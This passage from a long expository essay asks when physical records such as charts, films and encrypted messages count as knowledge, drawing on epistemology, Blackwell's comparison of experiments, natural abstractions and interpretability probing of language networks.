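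Flint could also reply that the ship's crew could have used the chart, while the kart could not have used its recordings. Suppose we rerun the voyage and order the crew back to the harbour before the storm. The helmsman picks up the chart and steers by it. If we give the kart a prize for a fast lap, it still bumps along the wall, because nothing connects its steering to the drive. This difference defeats the objection as far as the kart is concerned. But it doesn't separate the chart from the film on our ship, because the same crew could have watched the film. The chart and the film differ only in how long they take to use.

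Chloe Thompson distinguished two obstacles to using a record. It may be hard to reach, like a map that is far away or in a locked safe, or it may take a lot of processing to use. She would leave the first obstacle out of the definition of knowledge, since she wanted to say that a map at the bottom of the ocean still contains knowledge. The times below are invented, except for the last two reading times, which come from our earlier examples.

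| Record | Time to reach it | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Chart on the table | Seconds | Seconds |
| Chart in a watertight tin on the seabed | Months | Seconds |
| Film on a shelf in the cabin | Minutes | Up to 7 hours |
| Sealed message on the captain's desk | Seconds | More than $10^{50}$ years |

If total time determined whether a record counts as knowledge, the film would qualify more clearly than the sunken chart. Most people would probably say the opposite, so Thompson seems right that we ignore the time it takes to reach a record.

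However, we can't always separate the difficulty of reaching a record from the difficulty of reading it. Suppose the crew had dropped the private key overboard in a tin instead of destroying it. Nobody can read the message on the desk without the key, and the key alone contains no information about the harbour, but a diver who retrieved the key could quickly decrypt the message and find the right cove. If we ignore the effort of fetching things, the desk and the seabed together contain knowledge that neither contains separately. Whether the obstacle is distance or computing therefore depends on whether we ask about both places or only the desk.

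### An ability nobody exercises

The philosopher John Hyman holds that knowing a fact is an ability, the ability to be guided by that fact. People keep an ability when they aren't using it, as swimmers do on dry land. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, follows Hyman in finding a similar view in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle's example is a skater who keeps to the edge of a pond because he knows that the ice is thin. Knowing this is an ability to be guided by the fact in whatever he does, rather than to do one particular thing, since he could also warn a friend or go home.

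This takes more than a true belief. Longworth borrows an example from Jennifer Hornsby in which a usually reliable friend tells Edmund that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend has no idea whether it is and just wants Edmund to stay away, but the ice there happens to be thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because he believes the ice is thin, but not because it is thin, so he doesn't know that it is. A sailor who trusts the chart on which somebody always writes "5" is in the same position on the one voyage in eight when the harbour is in cove 5.

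The account fits the people on the doomed ship. The crew member who saw the harbour could have steered for it. The storm took away the opportunity, but the crew member kept the ability until the storm killed them. Longworth quotes Aristotle's remark that people with knowledge can contemplate what they know whenever they wish, as long as nothing external hinders them. The account also fits Flint's vacuum cleaner, which already has the ability today if its model of human psychology could guide its movements tomorrow.

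But the ability belongs to the crew, not to the chart. Suppose a machine had drawn the chart and nobody had looked at it. Then nobody aboard could yet act in the light of the harbour's position, although anyone could learn it in seconds. A defender of Hyman could say that the crew had the ability to acquire this ability. But they would also have had that second ability with the film, given a free day. They would have had it even without any records, because they could have turned the ship round and looked at the coast again. So for unread records, we again have to ask how much work remains before someone can use the information.

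Philosophers also disagree about what kind of ability knowledge is. Ryle's predecessor John Cook Wilson thought that knowing a fact means being capable of a conscious act of grasping it. Longworth argues that Ryle's proposal doesn't rule out a role for such acts, and that Ryle gives no good reason to prefer his own view. If Cook Wilson was right, we couldn't say whether the vacuum cleaner knew anything about people without finding out whether it was conscious. Flint could hardly use consciousness as a test, and the model would be worth worrying about whether or not the vacuum cleaner was conscious.

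### A function that a thing never performs

Ruth Millikan's theory of functions allows us to credit the chart itself. She holds, roughly, that a thing's function is to do whatever its predecessors did that explains why more of its kind exist. A sperm cell has the function of fertilising an egg, although very few ever do. Sailors keep making charts because earlier ones helped ships find harbours, so the sunken chart still has the function of guiding ships, even on the seabed. The stone has no such function, however much light from the harbour fell on it.

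But people also make films and fit data recorders for a reason. They want somebody to watch the film or analyse the data, so these records have functions too, and considering function doesn't change how the chart compares with the film. Even the sealed message has the function of telling the holder of the key where the harbour is, just as a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping. We therefore can't use function alone to distinguish a chart that nobody happened to read from a message that nobody was able to read.

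Functions also depend on history, which Thompson wanted to be able to ignore when judging an inscribed rock from outer space. On a Game of Life board, we might not be able to find out the history, because different boards can lead to the same next board. A defender of Millikan could reply that an inscription with the wrong history matches only by luck, like a stopped clock at the right time. That reply works for marks made at random, but not for a vacuum cleaner whose training produced an accurate model of people as a by-product, if the model never contributed to the vacuum cleaner's success. The match would not be luck, since the model came from data about people. The model might have no function, but Flint would still want to know that it was there.

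### Knowledge without a knower

Karl Popper argued that there can be knowledge that nobody has. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968), he distinguishes subjective knowledge, which consists of dispositions to act, from objective knowledge, which consists of theories, problems and arguments. He rejects the idea that a book is only paper with black spots until somebody understands it, and compares the book to a wasps' nest, which is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left.

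Popper's example is a set of logarithm tables that a computer calculates and prints. Libraries may find the books too cumbersome to use, and perhaps nobody will ever look up many of the figures. Popper says that each figure still contains objective knowledge, because somebody could understand the books. Even if the human race died out, visitors from space might one day decipher them. duck_master similarly guesses that, unless a rock has a proof carved on it, it doesn't know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. Mutual information can't account for these cases, just as it couldn't account for duck_master's multiplication.

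Popper defends the importance of objective knowledge with two thought experiments. In one, we lose all our machines and tools, and everything we have learned about using them, but keep our libraries and our capacity to learn from them. He thinks civilisation would recover after much suffering. In the other, we lose the libraries as well, and recovery takes many millennia. The libraries must therefore contain something important that is in neither our tools nor our heads.

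This is a strong argument that unread books matter, but the experiments also support the idea of counting the remaining work. Even without libraries, we would still have the rocks, plants and stars from which people originally learned their science. We could learn it all again, and the millennia are the time that this would take. At least where science is concerned, a large part of what the libraries provide is work that people have already done. (History and poetry are different, because nobody could rediscover a lost poem by looking at the stars.)

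The experiments also involve readers. If the libraries survived but nobody could learn from them, the books would be no more use to the survivors than blank paper. Popper could reply that visitors from space might still read them, since he requires only that somebody could decipher a book in principle. But this is a very weak condition. Anyone with enough patience could read the film, and in principle somebody could search for the key to the sealed message. Popper might exclude the stone because it doesn't state a theory, but the message does state where the harbour is.

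His objective knowledge also includes false theories, so it presumably includes the chart numbered from the wrong end. Counting false theories as knowledge makes sense in a study of how scientists find and remove errors, but it makes less sense for a sailor choosing a chart.

The physicist David Deutsch, building on Popper's work, defines knowledge as information that, once it exists in physical form in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to go on existing there. For example, genes that help organisms survive tend to spread, and sailors copy the charts that bring them home. This differs from Kolchinsky and Wolpert's question of whether information keeps a system going. Deutsch's definition doesn't mention a knower and applies to both genomes and books, so it is close to what Flint wanted.

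The sunken chart is not a counterexample, because the seabed is not a suitable environment for charts. Sailors heading for the same coast would have copied it. By contrast, the pattern of broken bonds in the stone may last for a million years, but only because stones are durable, not because of anything the pattern does.

The definition depends heavily on which environments we call suitable. Archivists copy old films, so the film may last as well as the chart does. An accurate chart of a coast that nobody wants to visit may not last. A chain letter with a false warning of bad luck for anyone who fails to pass it on can spread widely. Deutsch could reply that such a letter embodies some knowledge of how to get people to copy letters. That seems fair, and we speak of genes the same way. But then the knowledge that explains why a text survives may have little to do with the text's subject.

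### Somebody who could read it

Charlie Steiner, in a comment on Flint's post about action, explains why we want to count the sunken chart as knowledge. He says we expect people who can read maps to be around, so we class a map as knowledge before we have seen anyone use it. Steiner thinks that predicting a map's use from its atoms alone would give strange results in unusual cases. To see who might read the map, we would also need a model of its surroundings that treats some things there as agents with beliefs and goals.

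The suggestion explains why we might hesitate over a chart in a private code and become more confident on hearing that a second sailor knows the code. It also applies to the case of the doomed ship, as long as we consider whether sailors could read the chart rather than whether they will. Somebody who knew about the storm would expect nobody to read the chart, but would still expect that any sailor who picked it up could.

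On Steiner's view, a chart can stop being knowledge without changing. This would happen if the last person who could read its script died, even on the other side of the world from the ship carrying it. We may be willing to accept this, since a key also stops being useful when somebody changes the lock. A more serious problem for Flint is that we would have to identify the readers before we could identify the knowledge.

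The reader who proposed the helmsman's four conditions also tried to define knowledge that an agent could use but doesn't. On this proposal, a record contains knowledge accessible to the helmsman if we could get him to use it without changing him or the record very much, for instance by moving a map onto his ship. 10,000 hours of film from ships would contain some accessible knowledge of a coastline, but less than a map does, because the helmsman can't steer by the film until he has worked out what it shows. The reader noticed a difficulty with this definition. A helmsman who is going somewhere else would ignore the map if we handed it to him. To make him use it, we would have to change his destination, which might be a large change to him.

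Another question is how easily the helmsman must be able to consult the chart before he himself knows what is on it. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, discusses a similar question. In an imagined case, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, so he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga also wants to see it, and she remembers where the museum is. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

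Clark and Chalmers set fairly strict conditions for counting what is in Otto's notebook as something he believes. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, although they are less sure that this is necessary. If the helmsman treats the chart on his table in the same way, its contents might be part of what he knows. A chart in the captain's safe would not qualify. The film would not qualify either, even with a projector next to the wheel, because spending seven hours looking for a harbour is very different from remembering where it is.

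The exact limit is hard to set, since Inga might need a minute to recall an address she certainly knows. Some philosophers reject the whole argument and say Otto learns the address again each time he looks. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their conditions determine only whether a record is part of a particular agent's knowledge. The sunken chart does not meet those conditions, but Thompson could still say it contains knowledge.

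### An artefact for any finder

Chris_Leong doubted that knowledge could have a good definition independent of any goal. Flint replied by comparing two objects that arrive from outer space. One is an ordinary chunk of rock, and the other is an artefact that aliens inscribed with deep facts about the universe and designed so that any intelligent species that finds it can decode it. Flint asked whether there is really no objective difference between them.

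On Hyman's account, there is no knowledge in either the artefact or the rock while they drift through space, because neither can be guided by facts. The artefact's makers may have known a great deal, but they may be extinct. Millikan can easily distinguish the two, because only the artefact has the function of informing its finders. Popper would count the artefact as objective knowledge, but presumably not the rock, which states nothing. Deutsch can say that finders would preserve and copy the inscription if it helped them build better machines.

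Although nobody knows who the artefact's readers will be, we can still judge it by them if we compare it with the rock over many possible readers. Suppose we gave the artefact to a thousand civilisations and the rock to a thousand others like them. A century later, we would count how many in each group could build something they couldn't build before. Nobody could carry out this test, but Flint doesn't require a practical one. If the artefact works as intended, the difference between the groups will be large, whatever anyone means by "knowledge". The difference will also be objective even though it depends on readers, just as sugar's solubility is objective even though it depends on how sugar behaves in water.

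Even under this test, scientists with a good laboratory could use the rock to discover some of the same laws. But they could do much of this with rocks they already had, whereas the artefact saves them the work. The video camera that has been recording the cosmos since the beginning is a harder case, because a civilisation with enough time might learn more from it than from the artefact.

No artefact can be readable by every possible finder, because for any finder who decodes it correctly, we can imagine another who follows the same steps and then reverses every answer. The pebbles on our ship raised the same problem. So "any intelligent species" has to mean something like any species that is likely to exist. Perhaps such species can all count, notice repetition and prefer simple interpretations to complicated ones. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based only on humans.

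### Disputes about the word and about the world

Flint and somebody who holds that the sea destroyed only information can agree about everything that happened on the ship. They can also agree that the chart was accurate, that nobody used it and that a diver who found it could use it to reach the harbour. Popper would not think their remaining disagreement worth arguing about. He says that the meaning of "knowledge" is unimportant, although it is important to distinguish its senses. Hyman's disagreement with Popper about unread books is also largely about the word. Popper can accept that nobody knows the unread logarithms in the subjective sense, and Hyman can accept that somebody could learn them. The argument about Otto is less clearly verbal, because Clark and Chalmers claim that the notebook does the same job as memory, which we could investigate.

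Whether a particular agent could use a record, and after how much work, is a factual question. So is whether the chart would have been different if the harbour had been in another cove. In the case of the vacuum cleaner, two people could agree on every definition in this section and still disagree about whether its controls could reach the model of human psychology and how much processing they would need to do before acting on it.

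Steiner and Flint also disagree about method. In a comment on the opening post, Steiner suggested that knowledge is part of how we model systems as agents, and that how we should apply such a model depends on the context and our perspective. Flint hoped to start from physics and find the agents later. A way to pick out the chart from a complete physical description of the ship, without first identifying anyone who could read it, would be strong evidence for Flint's approach, but none of the views considered here provides one. Deutsch comes closest, but he still needs to say which environments are suitable, and for a chart these are the environments that contain sailors.

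## Whether usefulness can be defined without a goal

Suppose the captain has two slips of paper. One shows whether the harbour is in the western half of the coast (coves 1 to 4) or the eastern half (coves 5 to 8), and the other shows whether its cove number is odd or even. Both are correct, anyone can read either in a second, and each carries 1 bit of information about the cove. The captain is far out at sea with only enough water for one attempt, so he must choose between a western course along coves 1 to 4 and an eastern course along coves 5 to 8. Without a slip, his chance of finding the harbour is 1/2. The first slip raises it to 1, but the second leaves it at 1/2 because each half has two odd and two even coves.

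Another captain might prefer the second slip. Suppose the odd-numbered coves are too shallow for a deep-keeled ship and the even-numbered ones are too rough for a flat-bottomed boat. A captain choosing a vessel in port needs to know whether the cove's number is odd, and knowing which half it is in doesn't help.

The measures in the earlier sections give the two slips the same score when the target is the cove. V-information can score the first slip higher only if we choose the half as the target instead, and we would choose it because of the captain's decision.

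Chris_Leong doubted the idea of knowledge without a goal because of cases like this, where the importance of a fact varies greatly with the context and with what somebody is trying to do. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but he still wanted an objective difference between an ordinary rock and an artefact that teaches its finders physics. The two positions are compatible, just as it can be an objective fact that a plant is food for one animal and poison for another. It is still an open question how much we can say about a record's usefulness before anybody names a goal.

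An older definition includes a goal. According to *Thinking about Semantic Information*, the cybernetician Donald MacKay defined the meaning of a message by what it selects from the recipient's states of readiness for goal-directed activity. The first captain is ready to turn west on one word and east on another, and the slip about odd numbers selects neither turn.

Some epistemologists also make knowledge depend on what the knower cares about, though in a different way. Most say that a person can lose knowledge when the stakes are high. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, says that long odds matter instead, and that people often lose knowledge when checking before acting would be trivial. Suppose a sailor remembers that the harbour is in cove 5 and has the chart within reach. Not looking saves a second and risks a wasted afternoon, so the odds are long even though the stakes are modest. On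 Weatherson's view, the sailor may not know where the harbour is until he looks. This view concerns how good the evidence must be before someone can rely on it, so it doesn't help with the two slips, which are equally certain.

### Better for every goal

The careful chart is better than either slip whatever the captain wants, because anyone who has it could write both slips. The statistician David Blackwell turned this observation into a general method of comparison. Let $x$ be the cove. One record shows $y$ with probability $P(y\mid x)$, and another shows $z$ with probability $Q(z\mid x)$. The second is a garbled version of the first if some rule $G$ can produce it from the first without another look at the coast:

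$$Q(z\mid x) = \sum_y G(z\mid y)\,P(y\mid x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } z.$$

One record is a garbled version of another if it can be produced from the other by a rule, possibly random, that uses no further information about the actual case. By Blackwell's theorem, a second record is a garbled version of a first if and only if the first is at least as good for every decision problem, meaning every set of available actions and every way of assigning losses to them in each possible case.

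Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the idea of comparing records over all decision problems from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved one direction of the theorem, that a record is at least as good as its garbled versions. He also proved the converse for two possible states of the world, but left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for records with only finitely many possible values, and removed that restriction.

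One direction is easy. Someone with the first record can always garble it, pretend to have only the second, and act accordingly. For the other direction, suppose that no rule turns the first record into the second. We can mix any two rules by tossing a coin, so the tables of probabilities obtainable from the first record form a convex set, and the second record's table lies outside it. A hyperplane therefore separates them, which means that there are numbers $w(x,z)$ for which

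$$\sum_{x,z} Q(z\mid x)\,w(x,z) \;>\; \sum_{x,z}\sum_y G(z\mid y)\,P(y\mid x)\,w(x,z) \quad \text{for every rule } G.$$

Suppose a player names one of the possible messages $z$ and receives $w(x,z)$ if the harbour is in cove $x$. If the coves are equally likely, a player who names what the second record shows will do better on average than anyone can with the first. So if the first record can't imitate the second, the second is better for at least one goal.

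We don't have to choose a goal to use this ordering, because it covers all of them. Unlike mutual information, it also doesn't depend on how likely each cove is. Blackwell showed that the ordering is the same whether we judge records by their average loss under any weighting of the states or by their worst-case loss. We still have to specify how the weather and the light vary for a given cove, since this determines what a film or a stone might show.

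### Most pairs stay unranked

The ordering does not rank the two slips. Coves 1 and 5 both produce the word "odd" but are in different halves, so the word doesn't determine the half, nor does the half determine whether the cove is odd or even. Eight coves can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each division gives a slip with exactly 1 bit, and Blackwell's theorem ranks none of the 595 pairs of such slips.

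Having more bits doesn't guarantee a higher rank either. The chart that is right nine times in ten carries 2.25 bits, but it can't replace a reliable slip that carries 1 bit. The table shows the chance of success for three decisions.

| Decision | No record | Slip: which half | Slip: odd or even | Chart right nine times in ten | Careful chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western or eastern course | 50% | 100% | 50% | 94% | 100% |
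| Deep keel or flat bottom | 50% | 50% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Sail straight to one cove | 12.5% | 25% | 25% | 90% | 100% |

Only the careful chart is at least as good as every other record in every row. Even two instruments of the same kind can be impossible to rank. Suppose a depth sounding's error is equally likely to be anything up to a fixed limit in either direction. A sounding with a limit of 1 metre ranks above one with a limit of 2 metres, because adding or subtracting 1 metre on a coin toss turns the first into the second. But a sounding with a limit of 2 metres doesn't rank above one with a limit of 3, because no added noise turns the first into the second. By the theorem, the cruder instrument must be better for some unusual decision.

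Statisticians have a graded version of the comparison, called deficiency. The deficiency of one record relative to another measures how badly the first record's best imitation of the second can fail. If we score decisions by the chance of success, it is also the most that anyone could lose, over all decisions, by having the first record instead of the second. *On Experiments* (2025) shows how to calculate it by linear programming. The chart that is right nine times in ten has a deficiency of about 0.06 relative to the slip that gives the half, so using the chart instead lowers the chance of success by at most about 6 percentage points for any goal. The slip's deficiency relative to the chart is about 0.66, so the comparison favours the chart, and we found this without choosing a goal. For the two slips, the deficiency is 0.5 in both directions, so this measure favours neither.

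We can rank more pairs of representations if we consider fewer goals. Economists do this by considering only decisions in which a higher state of the world calls for a higher action. This restriction may be reasonable, but it makes the definition of usefulness depend on goals again.

This also affects Flint's two objects from outer space, a rock and an artefact. The rock may show where and when it formed, which the artefact probably doesn't record, so the rock is more useful to somebody who only wants to date it. The artefact therefore can't be better for every goal. If Flint is right that the two differ objectively, the difference must hold over some narrower range of goals.

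### The missing cost of computing

Blackwell's decision makers can use any procedure, including a search through $10^{77}$ possible keys. His ordering therefore ranks the sealed message and the chart equally, because encrypting the number on the chart produces a sealed message, and some rule, however impractical, recovers the number. The film also ties with the chart if we ask only about the cove. If we ask about the whole coast, the film ranks higher, and making a chart from it never counts as a gain.

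This seems easier to repair than the lack of a ranking. Suppose we allow only rules $G$ that a given agent has time to carry out. If every voyage uses fresh keys, the chart then ranks strictly above the sealed message, because the agent can encrypt quickly but can't decrypt quickly without the key. The easy half of the theorem still holds, provided that an agent with enough time to convert one record into another also has time to use the result. So an ordering can account for computing time without naming a goal. But it still doesn't rank the two slips, since both are as easy to read as a record can be.

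### Missing information as a constraint

The example of the medieval smith came from a comment by the researcher John Wentworth on Flint's post about action. Wentworth puts missing information on the same footing as a budget, or as the number of ploughs that a smith can make from a given amount of iron. It is a constraint that makes an agent act alike in states it can't tell apart. If $a(x)$ is the action in state $x$ and $r(x)$ is what the agent's record shows there, then

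$$r(x) = r(x') \;\Rightarrow\; a(x) = a(x').$$

We can measure what a record adds by counting the plans a captain can carry out with it. With eight coves and two courses, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible plans. A captain with no record can carry out only two of them, "always west" and "always east". The captain can carry out four plans with either slip alone, 16 with both slips, and all 256 with the chart.

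The count is the same for both slips and doesn't depend on what the captain wants, but the slips add different plans. The slip about the half adds the plan that always succeeds and its opposite, which always fails. The slip about odd numbers adds two plans that each succeed half the time. To say which slip is more useful, we have to put a value on the plans, which we can do using the captain's goal.

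Blackwell's ordering also separates what a decision maker can do from what they want. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) fixes the available actions and the initial probabilities and varies only the decision maker's goal. It shows that a decision maker can achieve a larger set of joint distributions of actions and states exactly when the information improves in the garbling order. In this sense, a better record gives its owner more options.

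Wentworth also includes a condition that Blackwell's model lacks. Writing a different symbol for each kind of iron helps only if the smith can act differently depending on the symbol. The sealed message differs for every cove, but it removes no constraint from a crew who can't open it. The condition gives the right result for all four records aboard the ship, but applying it requires knowing who the smith is and what the smith can do, and neither is specified for Flint's shipping container.

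### Finding the goal in the system

The reader who proposed building on mutual information called information accessible when it helps an object achieve a goal. This reader expressed goals as predicates, which are conditions that a situation either meets or doesn't, such as "the ship is in the harbour". An object learns for a given predicate if its experience tends to increase the range of situations in which the object meets the condition.

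The comment starts from an even simpler kind of know-how, which any object can have. A screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole of the right size, and to move in or out depending on which way someone turns it. Flint liked this idea because a capacity to fit in with an environment might not require a definition of goals at all, though accessibility still does.

If any condition counts as a goal predicate, then all information is accessible for some goal. For example, the stone on deck would meet the condition "splits where the light has weakened it". The comment hints at a restriction when it mentions significant goals that an object's learning tracks. We could then define a system's goals as whatever it gets better at over time. A captain who sails often gets better at reaching harbours. But a river that cuts its bed deeper also gets better at carrying water to the same place, from a wider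 range of rainstorms, and few people would credit it with a goal. Suntans raised the same problem for the action account. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid it by fixing survival as the goal, but then they are choosing the goal for the system.

Biologists face the same difficulty with bacteria. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth remarks that biologists describe *E. coli* as collecting information, keeping an internal model of the world and deciding what to do to achieve good things. The models biologists actually use for the bacterium are simple dynamical systems. It isn't obvious whether *E. coli* has goals or is only described as if it did.

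The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we take an "intentional stance" towards a system when we predict its behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Flint, commenting on an essay about Dennett, takes this idea to imply that nothing in the world settles whether a given system, even a person, is an agent. If so, there may be no fact about what a system's goals are, or about whether a record serves them. Flint adds that seeing through the idea of agency does not solve the practical problem of dangerous machines.

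We may not need to settle what a system really wants, because we can ask which goals a record would be useful for, whether or not the system has them. An accurate model of human psychology would help a robot vacuum cleaner with any goal that involves getting people to do something, but would help little with one that involves only carpets. This claim about the model is enough to explain why Flint would want to switch the machine off. It doesn't give a total score for usefulness, because that would require weighting the goals.

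### What is useful at a distance

If we avoid choosing a goal by averaging over all of them, and the average treats every cove alike, the 35 slips all tie. This is because renumbering the coves turns any slip into any other without changing the average. Yet sailors talk about the western half of a coast and hardly ever about its odd-numbered coves, probably because ships move continuously through space, so neighbouring coves usually call for similar courses. This would be true for pirates, fishermen and missionaries, although they want different things.

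Natural abstractions are an attempt to generalise such facts. duck_master puts the idea in a phrase when he says that abstractions throw away everything except what is useful at a distance. Let $X$ be the detailed state of some object and $Z$ the state of things far away from it. A summary $f(X)$ keeps everything relevant to them if

$$P(Z\mid X) = P(Z\mid f(X)),$$

and we want the smallest summary that does so. For a tank of gas, the positions of individual molecules make almost no predictable difference across the room, while the temperature and pressure do. The version in terms of redundancy, in which we keep whatever shows up in many separate places, is closely related. Wentworth's hypothesis is that very different minds will arrive at much the same summaries because they live in the same physical world.

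The idea does favour the right slip. Suppose a lookout far from the coast misjudges the harbour's position by up to two coves in either direction, with all five errors equally likely. The lookout can then name the correct half 85% of the time, but can say whether the number is odd only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. As distance grows, the lookout loses the ability to tell odd from even much faster than the ability to tell west from east. This calculation doesn't refer to the captain's goal.

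duck_master goes further and guesses that knowledge is actionable if and only if it is succinct when we describe it in terms of natural abstractions. Neither half of this seems right. "The harbour is in an odd-numbered cove" is a short sentence, and the words in it are ordinary enough, but it is useless to the first captain. The notches recording the moon's path are also simple. In the other direction, the list of a million points of rock and sand has no short description in any terms, yet a landing party could look up the point in front of them and act on it at once. We could say that "odd-numbered cove" isn't a natural category, but then the second captain has actionable knowledge that the proposal excludes.

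Flint's comments elsewhere raise two further doubts. The first is that ideas about which classes are natural reinforce themselves. When agents organise their activities around a classification, they change the world in ways that lead later observers to adopt it and build more around it. Suppose a harbour authority puts red lights on the odd coves and green lights on the even ones. Anyone at sea can then tell odd from even at a glance, and the division will look natural even to sailors who have never heard of the authority. The goals of earlier agents have therefore helped to determine what is useful at a distance. A defender of natural abstractions can answer that the lights are really there, and that an abstraction can be objective without being timeless. This seems a fair answer, but it means that goals remain part of the explanation, because natural abstractions reflect the effects of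 past goals.

The second doubt concerns what a concept refers to. If "thermodynamics" refers to whatever people shaped the concept to refer to, then watching the concept change over time may not be enough for us to work out what it refers to. We may have to know about the people who changed it and their goals. To explain their concepts, we would have to look at still earlier minds, and so on. This regress is a problem for accounts that define reference by design or selection. It is less of a problem for the equation above, which mentions only near and distant states, although we still have to decide what counts as distant and which details of $Z$ matter.

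Natural abstractions seem more promising as a guide to which goals are common than as a replacement for goals. Most agents can notice and influence only what survives at a distance, so most of their aims will probably concern such things, and a record of them will be useful to many agents. On this view, the artefact is better than the rock because it deals with regularities that affect almost any project, while the rock's special information is about itself. How far different minds share their categories is an empirical question. duck_master also leaves it to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, to determine whether the vacuum cleaner's representation of people is simple enough to act on.

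## Information that can be read out of neural networks and information they use

duck_master left part of the vacuum cleaner problem to interpretability, and a neural network is much easier to study in this way than a brain or a stone. An experimenter can record every number inside it, change some of them, and run it again on the same input. It is therefore possible to test separately whether a fact is decodable from the network and whether the network's behaviour depends on it.

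Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of the numbers.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. To look for parts of speech, for example, they run sentences through the network, train the probe on the activations for words labelled as nouns, verbs and so on, and test it on new sentences. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, while other probes have a layer or two of their own. In effect, a probe estimates V-information for a family of fairly simple predictors.

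*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) states a strong assumption behind probing, that a network represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that probes show what a network represents if representing something means carrying information about it. This is the correspondence account with a limit on the decoder, which is needed because an unlimited decoder could supply all the answers itself.

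Even a small probe can supply some of them. Activations usually reveal which word the network is processing, so a probe could memorise a list of words and their parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained probes to predict these labels too. The network can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language network from 2018:

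| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the second could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

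*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a network's activations can't contain the random labels. Each label depends only on the word's identity, which the activations may well contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the preference for simple probes altogether and argues that probing should estimate mutual information. But by the data-processing inequality, the activations could never score higher on that measure than the raw sentence, however much grammar the network had learned.

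Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the large probe but count what it costs. Suppose that Alice has both the activations $x$ and the labels $y$, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first $t_1$ labels in a plain code, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block, so with $S$ blocks the total is

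$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that needs many examples compresses the early blocks badly, so memorising is expensive. (Subtracting what the labels would cost with the finished probe leaves the cost of learning it, much like the area under the learning curve that Finzi and colleagues use to estimate epiplexity.)

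Description length detects memorising that accuracy does not reveal. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers correctly predicted 97.5% of the real labels and 91.9% of the random ones. With a related code that sends the probe explicitly, the real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones took 470. On the word embeddings underneath, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random labels still took more kilobits to send, 267 compared with 163.

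Researchers still use control tasks, often to check for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states would help a model if transplanted into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore also reports control probes trained on labels shuffled within each position, and all 50 real probes beat their controls.

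### Encoding what a task cannot use

A probe can pass these checks and still find information that the network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They trained another set on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets for tense, using sentences in the past and the present.

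For one type of network, the probe identified tense correctly 82.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the word embeddings the networks started with. In another comparison, which used all the training data, starting with random embeddings reduced the accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. So a network can contain information because of how it was built, even if that information didn't help with the task it was trained on.

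### Removing information and changing it

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by removing it and checking whether the network's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to detect a property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

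| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unaltered | Random directions deleted | Property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
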